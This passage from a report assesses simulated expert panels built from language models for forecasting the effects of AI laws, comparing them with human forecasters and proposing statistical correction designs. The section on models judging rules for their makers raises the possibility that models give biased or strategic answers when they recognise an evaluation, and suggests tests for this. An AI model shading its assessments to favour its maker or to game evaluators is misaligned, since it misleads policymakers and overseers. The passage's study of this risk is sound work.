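Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with other models. They also repeated the malware workshop described earlier and a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level.

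| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware: number of attackers with the most capable AI (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Ransomware: attempts per attacker per year with the most capable AI (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Ice sheets: sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming | 120 mm | About 65 mm | About 65 mm |

In the malware workshop, the two human discussion groups' estimates differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of these groups by 5 points, and the panel simulated with Opus 4.1 differed from the same group by 12.8. By this measure, both simulated panels were closer to that group than the other human group was.

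The ransomware results are less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of the number of attackers was almost six times higher than theirs. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, adding a standard percentage won't correct simulated estimates, because the error can change direction from one model to the next.

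The strongest argument for simulated panels is that they take little time and money. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, whereas the human version took weeks or months. A coordinator can therefore rerun a simulated panel whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

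### How the latest systems compare with human forecasters

The models in these studies are more than a year old, and AI forecasting has improved quickly since. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

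Other comparisons gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for this benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

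The leading systems are more elaborate than five personas on one model. The top system on ForecastBench breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A programme now has good reason to include such a system alongside its experts, and to score both, on questions such as whether Congress will pass an audit law by the end of 2029.

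### From hacking scores to the effects of laws

The case for simulated experts is weaker when they predict what a law would achieve. In the hacking tests, the panels could compare the hidden agent with other agents whose scores they knew. An equivalent test for audits would need a list of audit laws with measured effects, which doesn't exist. The only remaining check is whether simulated experts agree with a human panel, whose own accuracy is unknown.

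In other fields, language models have sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did, according to research cited in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). But an experiment usually measures one outcome soon after one treatment. An incident-reporting law works through regulators who learn from the reports and companies that react to the regulators, and its effects may take years to appear. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their approach suits harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market.

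A programme could narrow this gap by testing models on policies outside AI. It could collect evaluations published after the models' training data ended, such as studies of bank inspections or aviation reporting rules, and ask the models to predict the results. Poor predictions would be a strong reason not to use the models, though good predictions wouldn't prove that they can judge AI laws.

A model's answer to a question of value carries no authority by itself. If a simulated panel agrees that Congress should pass an audit law, that isn't an endorsement by any expert or citizen. A model can still predict how a defined group of people would answer, and a survey of that group can test the prediction. Barnett and colleagues note that models predict averages better than the views of particular groups, especially marginalised ones. Lorenz and Fritz cite similar findings from simulated surveys,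 where the averages matched those of real respondents but the answers varied too little. A simulated panel is therefore likely to understate disagreement, which is often what a legislator most needs to know about.

### Why more personas don't mean more experts

The ransomware study shows that simulated experts can make the same mistake. Its background sheet gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a payment rate of 30%. The human experts started from $550,000, which Lorenz and Fritz consider the correct reading. Four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Opus 4.1 personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

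Feedback then made the Claude panel worse. After seeing that its estimate was unusually high, the one persona that had started from the right figure cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000. This suggests that a persona can give in to the majority, although Bertolotti and Mari argue that simulated panels face little pressure to conform because no persona has a stronger personality than the others.

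Averaging removes only the errors that differ between panel members. If the errors of any two personas correlate at 0.8, then by the formula for discussion groups, five personas are worth 1.2 independent experts and 100 personas are worth 1.25. The 0.8 is an assumption, but there is evidence that the estimates depend less on the persona than on the model. In the ransomware study, first estimates from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the malware estimates by only two or three points.

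Human experts share errors too, as they did when forecasting the five cancer experiments. Using models from several companies helps because their estimates differ more, although two companies' models made the same mistake about the ransom. Adding weak models doesn't help. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the ten best did. A programme would probably do better with three or four strong models from different companies than with a hundred personas.

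The misreading also suggests an easy way to use simulated experts before the real survey. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question, every persona started from about $550,000. A designer could put each draft question to several models and review any wording that produces different interpretations. This wouldn't replace a pilot with people, who may misunderstand other wordings.

### Repeating published opinion

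The public documents used to train a language model probably include much of what experts have written about AI governance. If a researcher asks the model about third-party audits, its answers may reproduce the support that experts expressed in 2023. Treating the simulated panel as a second source would then count the same opinions twice.

Speed and Metwally's results are hard to interpret for this reason. Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. Speed and Metwally had told it to use only evidence available when the original experts met, but that instruction can't remove what the model learned in training. In a second test, Gemini agreed with the general direction of a new group of six clinicians' views on 19 of 20 statements about insomnia. This is better evidence, although the statements came from one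 of the published studies. Gemini's reasons didn't reflect practical experience as the clinicians' did.

Forecasting results have a similar weakness. For some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current price from a prediction market, which already reflects many people's judgements. Dominus (2026) calculates in a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line*, that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark reliably beat the price they received. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the problem isn't specific to AI. But a question about the effect of a compute threshold has no market price, so a model that depends on one would lose its best source of information.

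Language models that repeat published opinion do little harm if the aim is only to learn what experts already think about a well-known measure. Repetition matters more for new topics, where a programme most needs help and there is little published opinion to repeat. The coordinator can test for repetition by collecting the models' answers before the human panel's results become public, then comparing the two. If the models match the panel on familiar measures but not on new ones, they are probably repeating published opinion.

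### Models judging rules for their makers

Using language models to answer questions about AI rules raises a further problem, because the companies that would have to obey the rules also make the models. Jackson and colleagues call this a form of circularity. They add that models' answers could become biased or even strategic as the models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Some participants in their workshop worried about the lack of validation, but there was also strong interest in testing simulated experts because human experts are so scarce.

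The ransomware estimates offer a little evidence on whether models play down harm that AI could cause. A model that did so should have given low estimates. One Claude model did, but another gave very high ones, so there is no consistent sign of this bias. Still, estimating how much AI helps criminals is different from judging a law that would cost the model's maker money.

A more direct test would ask models from several companies about the same rule and vary which company it applies to. If each model predicts that the rule will work less well when it applies to the model's own maker, the programme shouldn't use models on that topic. Open-weight models widen the choice, but AI companies make those too.

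Even accurate estimates from language models may not persuade policymakers. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of simulated experts than of human ones, and suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight. A company that opposes an audit law would point out that no human expert had estimated the law's effects.

### Correcting the models with a random sample of human panels

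A mixed design uses people to correct the models. The programme draws 20 of its 100 topics at random. Human panels answer the questions on those 20, while the models answer the same questions on all 100. The overall estimate is then

human mean on the 20 + b × (model mean on all 100 − model mean on the 20)

where b is the slope of the line that best predicts the human results from the model results on the 20 shared topics. Suppose the human panels give the 20 measures an average of 60 for effectiveness, and the models give them 66. The models average 62 on all 100, and b is 0.9. The estimate is 60 + 0.9 × (62 − 66) = 56.4. The models' generosity cancels out, because it raises both of their means. The correction comes from the difference between those means, which suggests that the draw happened to favour measures with higher scores than the rest.

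The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation across topics between the human and model results. If S is the standard deviation of the human results between topics, n the number of topics with human panels and N the total number of topics, then

variance = S² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

With n = 20, N = 100 and r = 0.8, this is S² × (0.018 + 0.0064) = 0.0244 × S². Human panels alone would need to cover about 41 topics (1 ÷ 0.0244) to match it.

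| Correlation between human and model results | Human topics that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 57 |

The models roughly double the value of the human panels at a correlation of 0.8, but add the equivalent of only two topics at 0.3. The estimate of two topics is optimistic because the formula treats the slope b as known, and estimating b from 20 topics loses about one topic's worth of precision.

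The formula holds only under certain conditions, the most important being that the 20 topics are drawn at random from the 100. If the human panels take the topics that are easiest to staff, the correction may be wrong for the other 80. The model version, prompts and briefings must also be the same for all 100 topics. The human experts must answer without seeing the models' estimates, because seeing them could pull the experts' answers closer to the models' and make the correlation look too high.

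Nobody has measured this correlation for governance measures, and the 0.91 to 0.98 from the hacking benchmarks can't be used instead, so a programme has to estimate it from its own shared topics. With 20 shared topics, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.55 to 0.92, which correspond to between 26 and 62 human topics.

Small human panels also limit how closely a model's scores can correlate with the panels' averages. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between topics, and experts' answers on any one topic have a standard deviation of 20. With ten experts per topic, even a model that predicted every true score exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the panels' averages. With 40 experts per topic, the limit is about 0.95.

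The design improves only the overall mean. If S is 10 points and r is 0.8, the models' prediction for a single topic without a human panel would typically be off by six points, with a 95% margin of about 12 points, so a ministry that wants a figure for its own bill still needs a human panel. The design also only estimates what human panels would have answered, so any error that people and models share remains in the result.

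Barnett and colleagues have tried something similar with members of the public, who rated short stories about harms from generative AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A model aligned with those ratings then scored versions of the stories in which various policies were in force. The 31 policy options for political manipulation can form more than two billion combinations, far more than people could rate. The scores measure how much harm people would think a policy prevents, not how much it actually prevents, and the team recommends the method only for deciding which options deserve closer study.

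Once the 20 randomly chosen topics are complete, a programme with money left can choose extra topics for human panels. The topics on which different models disagree most are sensible candidates, because Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between models is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread within one simulated panel after feedback. The correction should exclude results from these extra topics, because the programme didn't choose the topics at random.
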